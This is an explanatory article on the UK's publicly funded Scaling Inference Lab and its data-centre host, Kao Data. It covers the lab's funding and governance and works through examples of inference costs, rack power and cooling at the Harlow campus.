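# The UK's Scaling Inference Lab and its host, Kao Data

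## What was announced in October 2026 and what the lab is for

In October 2026 CommonAI, a British engineering organisation, chose the data centre operator Kao Data to host the Scaling Inference Lab, a publicly funded testbed for new AI hardware. Inference means running a trained AI model to answer requests. The lab's engineers build racks of equipment around one unproven technology at a time, run real AI models on them and compare the results with commercial systems. PR Newswire's February 2026 launch release, *ARIA joins CommonAI to launch Scaling Inference Lab*, promised a lab inside real data-centre environments, which Kao Data will now provide.

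Kao Data (2026) lists the announcement under 20 October on its website, but the press release it issued from London over the newswire is dated 21 October. A German financial site reposted the release as *CommonAI selects Kao Data to host the UK's Scaling Inference Lab* (2026), with a summary line stating that CommonAI "will deploy at least five" as part of the agreement. The line breaks off before the noun, and five racks, five complete experimental systems and five megawatts of equipment would be very different commitments. Neither the headline nor the summary gives a campus, power figure, contract length or start date. No news organisation appears to have reported on the deal independently. The lab's main funder is the Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), a UK public body, whose programme page, *Scaling Compute*, does not mention Kao Data.

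Kao Data was founded in 2014 and builds and runs data centres for advanced computing, according to DatacenterDynamics' profile *Kao Data*. It has a campus at Harlow, east of London, and other facilities west of the capital, and it plans more in Park Royal and Greater Manchester. Knowing that Kao Data hosts the lab is therefore not enough to identify the lab's location.

CommonAI is a community interest company, a British legal form for businesses that trade for the benefit of a community. It launched in September 2025 to give smaller AI firms shared computing power and know-how (Tech.eu, *UK-based CommonAI launches to power AI startups with shared compute and IP*, 2025). Its members join separate engineering programmes, and the lab is one of two programmes under way, according to the law firm Mishcon de Reya in *CommonAI democratising AI infrastructure through collaboration*.

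### One request through a language model

A developer pays once to train a model but pays for inference on every request. But policymakers and investors have looked mostly at the cost of training, as IT Brief UK noted in *CommonAI wins GBP £16m grant for new AI inference lab* (2026).

Language models process text in units called tokens, which are often parts of words. Some suppliers also bill by the token. DataCenterNews Asia Pacific describes one, SCX.ai, whose customers pay for the tokens they use instead of buying hardware or renting a server.

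Suppose a user sends a document and a question totalling 2,000 tokens, and the model replies with 500. The model has 70 billion weights, the learned numbers by which it multiplies its input. Each weight takes up one byte, so the model fills 70 gigabytes. It runs on a single Nvidia H100, a data-centre GPU from 2022 that has 80 gigabytes of memory, reads from it at about 3.35 terabytes a second and can do roughly 1,000 trillion arithmetic operations a second.

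The model first processes the prompt, a stage called prefill. Software splits the text into tokens and turns each token into a list of numbers, and the chip passes these lists through the model's layers in order. Because the whole prompt is available from the start, the chip can fetch each weight from memory once and use it for all 2,000 tokens. Each use takes two operations, a multiplication and an addition, so the total is 2 × 70 billion × 2,000, or 280 trillion operations. These take at least 0.28 seconds, while fetching the weights takes about 0.02 seconds, so arithmetic limits the speed of prefill.

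During prefill the model also computes two further lists for every token in every layer, a key and a value. Later tokens need both. The model compares each new token with the keys of the earlier ones to work out which of them matter to it, and then mixes in their values in proportion. Since keys and values do not change once the model has computed them, the chip stores them. This store is the KV cache, and it saves the model from processing the whole text again for each new token. Its size in bytes is

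2 × layers × numbers per key × bytes per number × tokens.

The model stores a key and a value for each token in each of its 80 layers. Each key or value has 1,024 numbers, and each number takes two bytes, so every token adds about 0.33 megabytes and the 2,000-token prompt takes up about 0.66 gigabytes.

Prefill produces the first token of the answer. Decode then produces the rest one at a time, because the model needs each token to compute the next. For each token, the chip has to fetch all 70 gigabytes of weights and the KV cache, and it uses each weight only once. Fetching takes about 21 milliseconds and the arithmetic takes 0.14, so the arithmetic units are idle more than 99 per cent of the time. The full answer takes a little over ten seconds. Software turns the tokens back into text and usually sends it to the user as the tokens arrive.

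| Stage | Arithmetic | Time for arithmetic | Time to read the weights | What sets the pace |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prefill, 2,000 tokens together | 280 trillion operations | 280 ms | 21 ms | Arithmetic |
| Decode, one token | 0.14 trillion operations | 0.14 ms | 21 ms | Memory speed |

These times assume the chip reaches its rated speeds. Real systems fall slightly short, but the imbalance between the two stages is far too large for that to matter.

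Operators reduce the idle time by serving many users at once, because the chip can then produce a token for each user every time it reads the weights. With about 150 simultaneous requests, the arithmetic would take as long as the reading. But each user needs a separate KV cache, and the H100 has only 10 gigabytes left after storing the weights. That is enough for about 30,000 tokens, or twelve conversations of the length in this example. To serve more users, an operator has to spread the model over several chips, and the links between them then also affect performance.

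### Accelerators, racks, clusters and colocation

The H100 is an accelerator, a chip that does the arithmetic for AI models. GPUs, which began as graphics chips, are the most common accelerators, but several companies make other kinds.

Accelerators sit in servers, next to ordinary processors and memory, and the servers share a rack with the network equipment that connects them. A rack is a cabinet that the data centre powers and cools as one unit. Nvidia now designs the whole rack as a single machine. SemiAnalysis's *Datacenter Anatomy Part 2* describes the GB200 NVL72, a 2024 system with 72 GPUs in one rack, which draws 120 kilowatts and cools its chips entirely with liquid. In October 2026 Nvidia contributed its newest rack designs to the Open Compute Project, which publishes shared hardware designs. Power per rack has risen since the GB200 NVL72, and Nvidia gives 250 kilowatts as the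 upper limit under the new architecture, as Mitchell reported in *Nvidia backs open standards for AI factory builds* (2026).

The lab uses "cluster" to mean one of its experimental systems, which CommonAI builds with a named technology partner. In most of the industry, the word means any group of machines that a network joins into one computing system. ARIA has announced four clusters. Quettaflop AI is the partner for splitting a model across cheaper and older GPUs, Callosum for dividing work among different kinds of chip, Oriole Networks for switching data between chips with light, and Lumai for doing arithmetic with light.

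Colocation means renting space, power and cooling in a data centre for equipment that the tenant controls. Kao Data sells it by the quarter, half or full rack, at between 1 and 20 kilowatts, and also makes much larger deals for whole halls. Some publicly funded research computers are also housed this way. The Texas Advanced Computing Center, a university institute, chose the commercial operator Sabey Data Centers to host Horizon, a supercomputer for a facility funded by the US National Science Foundation (TACC, 2024). CommonAI's arrangement with Kao Data looks similar, with CommonAI running the lab's machines and Kao Data housing them.

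### From a good component to a working system

New hardware can perform well on a laboratory bench but bring little benefit once it has to work with everything else in a rack. ARIA's *Scaling Compute* (2026), a September article on getting from new chips to working systems, presents this gap as the reason for the lab. A chip in service also needs memory, networking, software, power and cooling, and limits in any of these can cancel out an improvement in the chip.

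A new accelerator that did arithmetic ten times as fast as the H100 but read memory no faster would be ten times as fast on a test of pure arithmetic. For the request above, it would cut prefill from 280 milliseconds to 28 but leave decode unchanged, so the user would wait about 10.5 seconds instead of 10.7, a gain of roughly 2 per cent. With a 20,000-token report and a 50-token reply, prefill makes up most of the wait, and the new chip would finish in about a third of the time. ARIA likewise says that a gain in one component may disappear at the level of the rack or turn out to be worth much more. The result depends on the workload, so it can't be determined by testing the component alone.

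Networks limit the benefit of improvements in a similar way. Splitting the example model across eight H100s, so that each holds an eighth of every layer, cuts the time for reading weights from 21 milliseconds per token to 2.6. But the chips must exchange partial results, typically twice in every layer, which makes 160 exchanges per token. If each exchange takes 20 microseconds, the exchanges add 3.2 milliseconds, which is more than the reading takes. Eight chips then produce tokens less than four times as fast as one. If a start-up offered memory that was twice as fast, it would shorten the time per token by only about a fifth, even if it worked as promised. Faster links between the chips would help more, though they would make no difference to a model running on a single chip.

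Software is harder to quantify. Programmers have written and tuned most AI software for Nvidia's GPUs, and a new chipmaker has to supply its own tools for translating a model into instructions for its chip. If those tools lack an efficient version of even one common operation, that step may have to run on a slower processor while the chip waits for the result.

A more efficient chip also cuts a rack's electricity use by a smaller percentage than its own. If accelerators draw 60 per cent of a rack's electricity, replacing them with ones that do the same work on half the energy cuts the rack's consumption by 30 per cent, because the memory, network and ordinary processors use as much as before. Cooling matters too, because a chip that gives off more heat than the cooling can remove has to slow down. It may therefore run slower through a day of steady traffic than it did in a short bench test.

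The lab uses what ARIA calls a structured pilot, a rack that tests one unproven technology inside an otherwise working system. That technology may be an accelerator, a type of memory or a link between chips. CommonAI has to get the rack working well enough for outside users to run AI models on it, then compare the whole system's performance with that of systems already on sale. ARIA wants a new experimental rack every six months, so that developers don't have to wait years between demonstrations.

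Large companies can build such systems for themselves. The lab is for those that cannot. ARIA, its funder, says that large, closed systems dominate the market and that start-ups and research groups have no open platform on which to show what their hardware can do. Nvidia's donation of its rack designs to the Open Compute Project complicates that explanation a little. Mitchell reported that the latest version of the specification includes interoperable infrastructure for connecting the parts of a rack. The specification is meant to give system builders a common framework, but that framework is for Nvidia's own Vera Rubin generation of products. A firm with a rival accelerator could learn from the designs how to power and cool a dense rack, but it would still need a complete system in which to demonstrate its chip.

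*Artificial Intelligence Testbeds at DOE* traces the US Department of Energy's public testbeds for unfamiliar computers back over decades. It describes them as next-generation machines of various sizes for rigorous and replicable testing. One of them, at Argonne National Laboratory near Chicago, has a purpose close to the British lab's. Researchers there want to find out how new accelerators, such as the SN40L from the American company SambaNova, could fit into future supercomputers and reduce their energy use. SambaNova sells its chips in finished systems, whereas CommonAI often starts with a part that has no system yet and has to build one around it before anyone can test it.

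## Who pays for the lab, who runs it and why Britain wants one

ARIA has committed £50 million to the lab and the Department for Business, Innovation, Science and Trade (BIST) has added £20 million, according to the lab's official web page, ARIA's *The Scaling Inference Lab*. The government has also linked the lab to a £100 million scheme for buying new AI technology, but that money goes to the companies that win contracts, not to the lab's racks.

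### From research grants to a testbed

The lab grew out of Scaling Compute, a research programme that ARIA started in 2024 to make large-scale AI radically cheaper. According to ARIA, the programme's director, Suraj Bramhavar, had found ideas between computing and physics that existing funders and investors struggled to support. ARIA first funded 12 projects. Some teams looked for new ways to do the basic calculations, such as using the noise and randomness that designers of digital chips normally try to suppress. Others worked on the links between chips, or on software that estimates a system's speed, power use and cost before anyone manufactures it.

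Commercial hardware kept improving while these teams worked, so by early 2025 ARIA was continuously comparing their results with it. Those comparisons did not show how a promising component would perform in a complete system, so ARIA set up the lab to find out. ARIA now puts the Scaling Compute budget at nearly £100 million. The lab is part of that programme, so its £50 million is probably about half of the total, though ARIA gives no breakdown.

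On 26 February 2026 CommonAI (2026) announced that ARIA had joined it as a member and awarded it £16 million, the first part of the £50 million. Neither organisation appears to have published a date for the remaining £34 million, or any targets that CommonAI must meet to receive it.

The government became the lab's second funder in June, when it promised at least £20 million more in its *UK AI Hardware Plan* (2026) so that the lab could take on more companies and build larger systems. The money comes from £120 million for AI hardware innovation, and the whole Plan totals more than £1.1 billion of public and private money.

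The UK government now labels the Plan as a publication of Keir Starmer's administration, which has since been replaced. The science department behind the Plan was abolished in a wider reorganisation, as Coleman and Lawrence mention in *The new AI taskforce should have one mission*. ARIA's page still listed £20 million from BIST in late November, so the promise seems to have survived, although ARIA no longer says "at least" £20 million.

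### What the government wants from it

Ministers divide a new chip's path into four stages: development, demonstration, deployment and production at scale. They see the lab as part of the demonstration stage. According to the Plan, British firms can design chips and build small prototypes, but often cannot get access to working data-centre systems to show customers what their products do. Without that evidence, customers hesitate to buy and investors to fund the next stage, and ministers fear that the technology will then make its money abroad. The Council for Science and Technology's *CST Advice on a Sovereign AI Chip Design Industry* had already recommended giving small chip companies and academics affordable and timely access to facilities.

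Britain also expects to need far more computing. Salmon (2026), in *The AI Research Resource and the UK’s compute needs*, reported that the consultancy Technopolis, working for BIST, put current demand at 33 to 40 billion H100 hours a year and forecast 1.1 trillion by 2031. The forecast covers all AI computing, not only inference. Supplying 1.1 trillion hours in a year would take about 125 million H100s running day and night. At 700 watts each, they would draw nearly 90 gigawatts, well above the country's peak electricity demand. Britain could not meet the forecast demand for computing at home with 2022 hardware like the H100, though newer chips do more work per watt and data centres abroad can take some of the load.

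The government is offering to become an early customer so that successful tests lead to sales. On 31 August 2026 it opened four competitions under a procurement scheme run by Sovereign AI, its £500 million fund for British AI companies. BIST and the lab lead the competition on computing efficiency, according to the UK government's *£100 million competition to back British AI companies to fix public services*. The other three cover the health service, defence and the security of AI agents.

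Applicants to the lab's competition propose hardware or software for the AI Research Resource, the national group of research supercomputers. Their proposals should make it more efficient or help it combine different kinds of chip. According to Sovereign AI's *Procurement*, the scheme is open only to start-ups and small and medium-sized companies registered in the UK, and offers up to £100 million over its lifetime, with no separate figure for computing. Winners keep their intellectual property, and the government can pay them in advance where appropriate. Sovereign AI's staff, the departments involved and independent experts judge the applications. The lab is not among the named judges, which avoids a conflict of interest if a company whose hardware it is testing applies.

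A much bigger order has already gone to one of the lab's partners. The Plan included £750 million for a supercomputer that mixes several kinds of chip. Of that, £150 million was for an advance market commitment, a promise to buy products that meet set standards once companies have developed them. Ministers had intended to choose the suppliers in the summer, but it was December when they awarded £146.8 million to Fractile, OLIX and Lumai (Business Quarter, *Britain awards £146.8m in AI hardware contracts*, 2026). The Department for Business, Innovation, Science and Trade's *British AI hardware pioneers backed with over £140 million in further support* (2026) puts the expected number of new jobs at 450.

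Lumai is the partner for the lab's fourth cluster. When ARIA described the first clusters in September, it listed three, none of them Lumai's. The government therefore probably chose Lumai without waiting for a full trial at the lab, though the Plan presents such trials as a way to reduce customers' risk.

| Date | Event | Money |
|---|---|---|
| 2024 | ARIA starts Scaling Compute with 12 projects | Nearly £100m by 2026 |
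| September 2025 | CommonAI launches | None announced for the lab |
| 26 February 2026 | ARIA joins CommonAI and launches the lab | £16m, out of £50m |
| 8 June 2026 | Government publishes the UK AI Hardware Plan | At least £20m more for the lab |
| 31 August 2026 | Competition on computing efficiency opens | A share of up to £100m, for suppliers |
| September 2026 | ARIA advertises for a lab director | None |
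| October 2026 | CommonAI chooses Kao Data as host | Not disclosed |
| December 2026 | Government orders chips from three British firms | £146.8m, for suppliers |

### CommonAI and its members

CommonAI CIC receives ARIA's grant, builds the racks and runs the lab. As a community interest company, it must satisfy a public regulator that its work benefits a community, and it must report on that work every year. It may trade and make a profit, but the law prevents it from simply giving its assets to its owners and caps dividends to any shareholders. These rules make it hard for anyone to get rich from a publicly funded lab. Which start-ups CommonAI works with and whether it publishes disappointing test results depend instead on its agreements with ARIA and its partners, which do not appear to be public.

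Anthemis, a firm that invests in young companies, founded CommonAI with Cambridge AI Venture Partners, which consists of Andy Hopper, Robert Mullins, Gavin Ferris and Mike Halsall. CommonAI is a community interest company, with Hopper as chair and Ferris as chief executive. A second company, CommonAI Compute Ltd, arranges access to GPUs at lower cost.

At the launch, Anthemis (2025) said it would raise a series of venture funds under the CommonAI name, and that the companies the funds invested in would have access to the platform. This could create a conflict of interest if a fund one day owned part of a start-up that wanted a place in the lab. Ferris called the community interest company "unconflicted", and its legal form keeps it separate from the funds. The risk is not immediate, since the first fund is for AI in heavily regulated industries such as finance and health care, not for chips.

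Start-ups, larger firms, universities and investors can join whichever of the community interest company's programmes suit them. The members of a programme develop technology together, and the material they share can include models, training data and hardware designs. They can use the results in their own products and license them commercially, and CommonAI later releases some of the work as open source, according to Mishcon de Reya's *CommonAI* (2026), an article by the lawyers who helped to set up the structure. ARIA leads and funds the lab through its own membership. CommonAI is also looking for members abroad. Intralink, a consultancy recruiting them in Japan, says that members share infrastructure but keep their intellectual property and control of their data.

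ARIA cites OpenTitan as evidence that this way of working can succeed. OpenTitan is an open-source design for a security chip, which several organisations developed together through lowRISC, another community interest company in Cambridge. Members of Cambridge AI Venture Partners were involved, and the chip now ships in Google's Chromebook laptops. This makes OpenTitan a good precedent for shared engineering, but it is less helpful for the lab's other task, testing hardware. The OpenTitan partners were all working on one design, whereas the companies whose hardware CommonAI has to test may compete with one another, and the results may help or hurt their chances of raising money.

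### Who chooses the partners and who owns the results

Organisations that want to take part in a future cluster submit an expression of interest to ARIA, and CommonAI runs the selection. Each cluster needs at least one outside partner. ARIA pays to assemble and test the system, while the partner must make a "matched" contribution to developing its technology. The contribution can be money, technical work or both, so a start-up with little cash can offer its engineers' time or its own hardware. ARIA's page doesn't give a ratio for the match or CommonAI's selection criteria.

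Leaving the choice to engineers makes sense. techUK (2026), the trade association for the technology industry, summarised a June discussion in which participants said that government lacks the technical knowledge to pick hardware architectures and that industry has to supply it. CommonAI's engineers have that knowledge, and they also have to make the chosen parts work. But outsiders have no way to check their choices, because ARIA has named the winners without explaining why CommonAI preferred them to other applicants.

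The list of partners has already changed. The June 2026 version of ARIA's *The Scaling Inference Lab* listed Callosum, Oriole Networks and Sequrity.AI as the first partners besides CommonAI. Sequrity.AI was to provide software for the first clusters and help compare them with the best commercial systems. By late November, ARIA had removed Sequrity.AI from the page and added Quettaflop AI and Lumai. It had also removed a sentence promising a new rack every six months, but it had repeated that schedule in its September article and may still intend to keep to it.

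Who owns the lab's results depends on the type of result. If CommonAI's usual rules apply, a start-up that brings a new chip would keep the rights to it. Software that members write together, such as code to connect that chip to the rest of the rack, would go into the shared collection, where members could use it first and the public might get some of it later. For measurements, Ferris has promised "open benchmarks", which suggests that outsiders will at least be able to see the tests. Neither ARIA nor CommonAI has said publicly whether a partner may delay or block publication of a poor score. A start-up might refuse to take part without that right, but if partners have it, the published results will make the technology look better than it is.

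The lab also lacks a director. ARIA advertised the post in September 2026 and was still inviting applications on 25 November. Although CommonAI has chosen a host, the new director will still have to work out how the lab will be run and governed, and who will pay for it when the present grants end.

### The argument for open, mixed systems

Bramhavar thinks most of the industry pursues performance in an unnecessarily expensive way. Large suppliers combine more and more of the same chip in closed systems and design each part to fit the others. He expects costs to fall "at a much faster rate" if engineers instead use low-power chips, connect them with new kinds of network and software, and publish the interfaces between the parts.

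Open interfaces matter most to small companies. In a closed system, the supplier decides how the accelerator exchanges data with the network, how the software divides up the work and often how the rack is cooled and powered. A start-up with a better network switch has to persuade the supplier to support it, or find the money to build everything else as well. With open interfaces, it could replace only the switch, and a buyer could see what difference that made. Other companies could improve the memory or the accelerators.

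The Centre for British Progress, a think tank, makes a related argument in an article featured on ARIA's page for the lab. It says that AI hardware start-ups need somewhere to show their products to customers, and that Britain is uniquely placed to provide it. For a company with an unfamiliar product, a rack that customers can try may be worth more than another research grant. The claim about Britain is less convincing, because the United States has long had public testbeds.

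Some established companies also support the lab. Ralph Wittig, a research head at the chipmaker AMD, says open testbeds are essential to progress in machine learning. Wei-Han Lien, the chief architect of Tenstorrent, which makes AI accelerators, rejects closed systems outright and wants racks that combine parts from many suppliers. Both men know the technology well, but their employers compete with Nvidia and would benefit if customers could easily swap one supplier's parts for another's.

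### The argument for integration and scale

Integrated systems do well because a supplier that designs the chips, links and software together can make the chips communicate faster. In the earlier example of eight H100s, each token took 2.6 milliseconds of reading from memory and 3.2 milliseconds of exchanges between the chips. If the supplier cut each exchange from 20 microseconds to 5, the exchanges would take 0.8 milliseconds per token, and the system would produce tokens about 1.7 times as fast with the same chips and memory. Engineers who combine parts from different companies may struggle to achieve this, because an interface that has to work with many products is rarely the fastest for a particular pair. Bramhavar's preference for many low-power chips makes the problem harder, since splitting a model among more chips usually means more communication.

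British researchers already depend on such systems. Isambard-AI, the national supercomputer in Bristol, has 5,400 of Nvidia's Grace Hopper superchips, each of which closely connects an ordinary processor and a GPU, according to the University of Bristol's *UK Sovereign AI*. The government's next large machine is supposed to use a mix of chips. Ministers say in the Plan that AI work is becoming more varied and that different chips suit different tasks. If they are right, a uniform system will waste money on jobs that a cheaper chip could do. The second cluster will test this directly.

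A second objection is that start-ups have less need of a public lab to give them an open platform, because the large suppliers are making their technology more open without Britain's help. Nvidia gave rack designs to the Open Compute Project in October 2026 and, Mitchell reported, also released software for configuring networks, checking clusters and managing racks. It joined AMD, Google and Meta in publishing a common specification for data-centre buildings, power and cooling. It is also working with Google so that the two companies' network cards can communicate with each other.

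The lab could also benefit from these releases. Nvidia's latest rack specification accepts standard 19-inch equipment, so CommonAI might be able to use the published power and cooling designs and spend its own time on the experimental part. But Nvidia has mainly opened up the equipment around its chips. It still controls the GPUs and the main software programmers use to run models on them, both of which a rival accelerator has to replace. A start-up would also still need money and engineers to build a working rack from the designs.

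Speed may be the best argument for the integrated suppliers. Imagine a rack with five kinds of part, each a fifth of its cost. A start-up that halves the cost of one kind cuts the cost of the rack by 10 per cent. If start-ups did this for all five, one every six months, the cost of the rack would halve in two and a half years. A large supplier that made the same work 30 per cent cheaper every year would have cut the cost by 59 per cent in that time. The open system would be cheaper only if several companies improved their parts at once. If all five were finished in a year, its cost would fall by 50 per cent, compared with 30 per cent for the supplier's. Bramhavar is betting on this parallel progress, and so far there is little public evidence on whether it will happen.

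The lab's budget is small compared with private investment in AI. Fractile, one of the three firms that won government orders in December, raised more than twice that budget, £165 million, in a single funding round in May 2026. Private companies have committed £28 billion to data centres in the government's AI Growth Zones, 400 times the lab's budget. When the advance market commitment was still £100 million, the science secretary, Liz Kendall, admitted that the figure "sounds small" (Smyth and Heikkilä, 2025, *UK government will buy tech to boost AI sector in $130M*).

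Sovereign AI has faced a similar complaint, because its £500 million is small next to the €200 billion that the European Union hopes to mobilise. The law firm CMS replied that money spent on shared assets, such as datasets and laboratories, achieves more than the sum suggests because many companies can use them. The same reasoning applies to the lab if later partners can reuse its racks, software and test methods, but less so if every new technology needs its own system.

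The lab also has a much smaller job than a commercial operator, which needs thousands of racks to serve its customers. At £7 million a rack, including staff and hosting, £70 million would pay for one rack every six months for five years. That may well be enough to find out whether a technology works in a complete system, but it would not cover developing the technology. The UK government's *A decisive shift to power British AI* warns that a new chip can take years and cost millions before its makers know whether it works, and the partners have to find most of that money elsewhere.

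## What the host data centre has to supply

Kao Data has to supply power, cooling and network links that CommonAI can keep rearranging. CommonAI will bring in hardware that nobody has run in a data centre before, and ARIA wants a new rack of it every six months. Most colocation customers install equipment that already works and leave it running for years. The terms of the hosting deal are not public, but most of these needs are clear from the lab's purpose.

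### How a testbed differs from an ordinary tenant

Colo-X's *KaoData, London Road, Harlow, CM17 9NA*, which draws on a visit in August 2023, lists 5 kilowatts per rack as standard at Kao Data's Harlow campus. Nvidia's GB200 NVL72 rack draws 24 times as much. Some of the lab's racks may need far less than Nvidia's because ARIA favours low-power chips, but CommonAI has to compare them with commercial systems and may want to install one next to them. Prototypes also fail more often than finished products, so each experimental rack needs its own protected circuit to keep a faulty power supply from tripping a breaker and shutting down the neighbouring rack.

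External network links are easier to supply. A 500-token answer is about 2 kilobytes of text, so thousands of people could use the lab's models at once without filling an ordinary fibre connection. Loading the 70-gigabyte model from the earlier example would take about a minute at 10 gigabits a second. Colo-X counted five network operators at Harlow, and Kao Data also advertises direct links to the big cloud providers. Cabling inside the hall could be harder, because a partner with a new kind of network may need to run its own fibre between racks.

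The host has to let engineers from CommonAI and its partners work at the racks without giving them access to other customers' machines. Tenants with working equipment seldom need to visit, because they can ask the data centre's staff to swap a failed drive or restart a server, a service called remote hands. Those staff can't debug a prototype chip, so the engineers will have to spend days at the rack with test instruments. Kao Data sells private cages for this kind of separation, according to its *AI & HPC*. A customer can add biometric locks and mix hardware, power densities and cooling methods inside one cage. But a cage usually holds about 34 racks or more, and at ARIA's intended pace the lab would build only ten racks in five years.

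The lab also needs empty rack positions with power and pipes already in place. Kao Data says it installed the UK's most powerful supercomputer in 20 weeks during the pandemic. One rack should take much less time, but if it did take 20 weeks, CommonAI would have only six weeks for testing before the next one arrived. Each new rack changes the airflow around it. Kao Data uses computer models to simulate the airflow of every AI deployment, and may have to do this twice a year for the lab.

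### From the chip to the outside air

Nearly all the electricity a rack uses turns into heat, so a host that supplies 130 kilowatts must also remove 130 kilowatts of heat. In an air-cooled rack, fans blow cool air over metal fins on the chips and push the warm air out at the back. If the air warms by 10 degrees, removing 130 kilowatts takes about 11 cubic metres of air a second. That air would have to move at 9 metres a second to pass through the front of a rack 60 centimetres wide and two metres high. Kao Data offers air cooling for racks of up to 40 kilowatts, which would need a speed of less than 3 metres a second. Fan power rises roughly with the cube of the speed, so the 130-kilowatt rack would need more than 30 times as much fan power as a 40-kilowatt one.

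Water carries far more heat than the same volume of air, so about three litres a second, warming by the same 10 degrees, would remove the full 130 kilowatts. In direct-to-chip cooling, the water flows through a cold plate, a metal block with fine channels inside that sits on top of the chip. Pipes take the warmed water to a heat exchanger, where it passes its heat to the building's separate loop. The two liquids never mix, so dirt or a leak in one experimental rack should not affect the rest of the hall. The building's loop then runs to a chiller, which works like a refrigerator and releases the heat outdoors.

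Cold plates reach their limit when the chip gets too much hotter than the water. If the gap grows by 0.03°C per watt of chip power, a 700-watt chip such as the H100 would run 21°C above the water, and a 2,000-watt chip would run 60°C above it. With water at 40°C, the bigger chip would reach 100°C, hot enough for many processors to slow down. The host can supply colder water, but its chillers then use more electricity. They also have the least spare capacity on the hottest days, when they must release heat into warmer air.

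Kao Data's first Harlow building, which started without this kind of refrigeration, uses indirect evaporative cooling, according to Computer Weekly's *Kao Data opens doors on first phase of 200m datacentre campus*. Outside air, cooled by evaporating water, takes heat from the air in the hall through a heat exchanger. NAFEMS's *How Kao Data used digital twin technology to build UK's first free-cooled* repeats the company's claim that no British colocation site had relied entirely on free-air cooling before. The method uses little electricity, but it works less well in humid weather, when water evaporates more slowly. It also depends on moving air through each rack, so it doesn't raise the limit on rack power.

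Even a liquid-cooled rack usually needs some air cooling. Cold plates cover the accelerators and other hot chips, while fans often cool the power supplies, storage and network cards. If the plates remove 80 per cent of the heat from a 130-kilowatt rack, the air still has to remove 26 kilowatts, as much as five standard racks at Harlow produce. A testbed also needs both air and liquid cooling because CommonAI cannot know which one the next start-up's hardware will use.

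SambaNova is selling air-cooled inference racks for existing telecoms and colocation sites because new AI data centres take too long to build, according to Anthony (2026), in *AI data centers delays push inference chips into existing sites*. If a low-power design from the lab stayed under about 40 kilowatts a rack, its makers could also sell to buildings without liquid cooling, even if each rack did less work than Nvidia's.

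### Kao Data's campuses

Kao Data says its portfolio totals more than 237 megawatts of computing equipment, including sites under development or only planned. The Harlow site is the best documented. The company also has a data centre in Slough, west of London, for which HDR's *Non-technical summary* (2023) supported an environmental permit application. It plans a 40-megawatt data centre in Stockport, Greater Manchester.

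| Harlow building | Stated capacity | Status | Standby generators when complete |
|---|---|---|---|
| KLON-01 | 8.8MW | Open since 2018 | 7 |
| KLON-02 | 10MW | Open | 7 |
| KLON-03 | 17.6MW | Handover expected in late 2026 | 11 |
| KLON-04 | Not settled in March 2025 | Planned | Not settled |

The 10-megawatt figure comes from MSP Channel's *Kao Data's second, 10MW Harlow Data Centre is live*, while Colo-X gives 8.8 megawatts for each building.

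KLON-03 looks the most suitable of the three for dense experimental racks. In March, Kao Data (2025) promised that it would support racks of up to 130 kilowatts, with direct-to-chip liquid cooling and air cooling in the same hall. Spencer Lamb, Kao Data's chief executive, later told Data Centre Magazine (2026) that the company had "reconfigured" the building to cool chips directly with liquid from a chiller-based system. He said this had doubled its capacity compared with the first two buildings. The 17.6 megawatts announced in 2025 is exactly twice 8.8, so Lamb was probably describing that capacity, not a further increase.

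Harlow's power supply is designed for customers who cannot tolerate an interruption. According to HDR's *Non-Technical Summary* (2025), written for the campus's own permit application, each building has two separate feeds, either of which can carry the full load. HDR put the reliability of the grid connection at 99.999981 per cent for 2022/23, or about six seconds without power in a year. If the grid fails, the site can store enough fuel to run the generators at full output for 48 hours. A test lab needs this protection less than a bank does, because engineers can restart an interrupted trial, but every tenant's rent probably includes part of the cost of the generators.

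### How much room Nebius leaves

In June 2026 the cloud company Nebius agreed to take 22 megawatts at Harlow for ten years. Part of the space is for Nebius Token Factory, a service that runs open AI models for other companies. Kao Data described KLON-03's direct-to-chip cooling as one of the benefits for Nebius. By August, Lamb said that Nebius was installing its hardware at the campus.

The agreement is for 22 megawatts, which is 4.4 more than KLON-03's stated capacity. Nebius may also be using space in another building, or the 22 megawatts may include power for cooling. But Lamb called it "22MW of Nvidia GPUs", which suggests the figure covers only computing equipment.

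KLON-03 may also be able to carry more than 17.6 megawatts. HDR's permit application lists 11 standby generators of 3.2 megawatts each. Two are spares, so the other nine, which supply 28.8 megawatts, must be able to carry the building's maximum load. If cooling and other overheads add a fifth, 22 megawatts of computers would need 26.4 megawatts, or nine generators, while 17.6 megawatts of computers would need only seven. The application is therefore consistent with 22 megawatts of computers, but engineers also size generators for the hottest days, when chillers draw much more than their average, so the extra two may be for that. The Environment Agency, which regulates large generators in England, granted the permit on 3 June, five days before the Nebius announcement (Environment Agency's *Permitting Decisions* (2026)).

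The three buildings have a stated total capacity of 36.4 megawatts. Subtracting Nebius's 22 megawatts leaves 14.4, or 18.8 if KLON-03 can hold the whole deployment. Existing customers use part of that. Colo-X found the first building about half full in 2023, with 3 to 4 megawatts in use, but KLON-02 has no comparable public figure. Ten lab racks at 130 kilowatts each would need 1.3 megawatts, which would fit in one of Kao Data's larger 2.2-megawatt suites. Harlow may therefore have enough power for the lab but little free space in the building designed for the densest racks.

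More buildings could solve that. *Kao Data Announces Major Expansion of Harlow Campus* (Driver, 2025) reports plans for two new data centres there, including KLON-03, and Data Center Map's *Kao Data Harlow Campus* lists the campus's eventual capacity as 83 megawatts. None of this shows that the lab will be in Harlow, and in February CommonAI promised "data-centre environments", which could mean more than one site.

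### The electricity for one rack

A 130-kilowatt rack at full load all year uses

130 kW × 8,760 hours = 1,138,800 kWh, or about 1.14 GWh.

*Can the UK Produce a Frontier AI Company?* (2025), a guest post for Kao Data by the software founder Jennifer Umoke, cites the company's research on electricity prices. Umoke puts the cost of a gigawatt for 12 months at about £1.8 billion in Britain and £438 million in the United States, which works out at about 20.5p and 5p per kilowatt-hour. At the British price, electricity for the rack costs about £234,000 a year.

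Kao Data has a reason to stress high prices, since data centres want the relief that the government gives to other heavy users of electricity. Its figure of 20.5p is still below the UK average of about 26p for 2023, including taxes, in the government's international comparison of industrial prices. That average covers firms of many sizes, and the largest users generally pay less per unit, so 20.5p is plausible for a big data centre. The figure does not measure what Kao Data itself pays or what it charges CommonAI.

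The data centre also uses electricity for cooling and lighting, and loses some in its electrical systems. Power usage effectiveness (PUE) is the electricity a whole data centre uses divided by the electricity that reaches its computing equipment. Kao Data gives a PUE of 1.2 for its AI suites, so these overheads add 20 per cent to the rack's own consumption, raising the total to about 1.37 GWh and the cost to £281,000.

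| Price used | Rack alone, per year | With a PUE of 1.2 |
|---|---|---|
| 20.5p, Kao Data's figure for Britain | £234,000 | £281,000 |
| 26p, official UK industrial average for 2023 | £296,000 | £355,000 |
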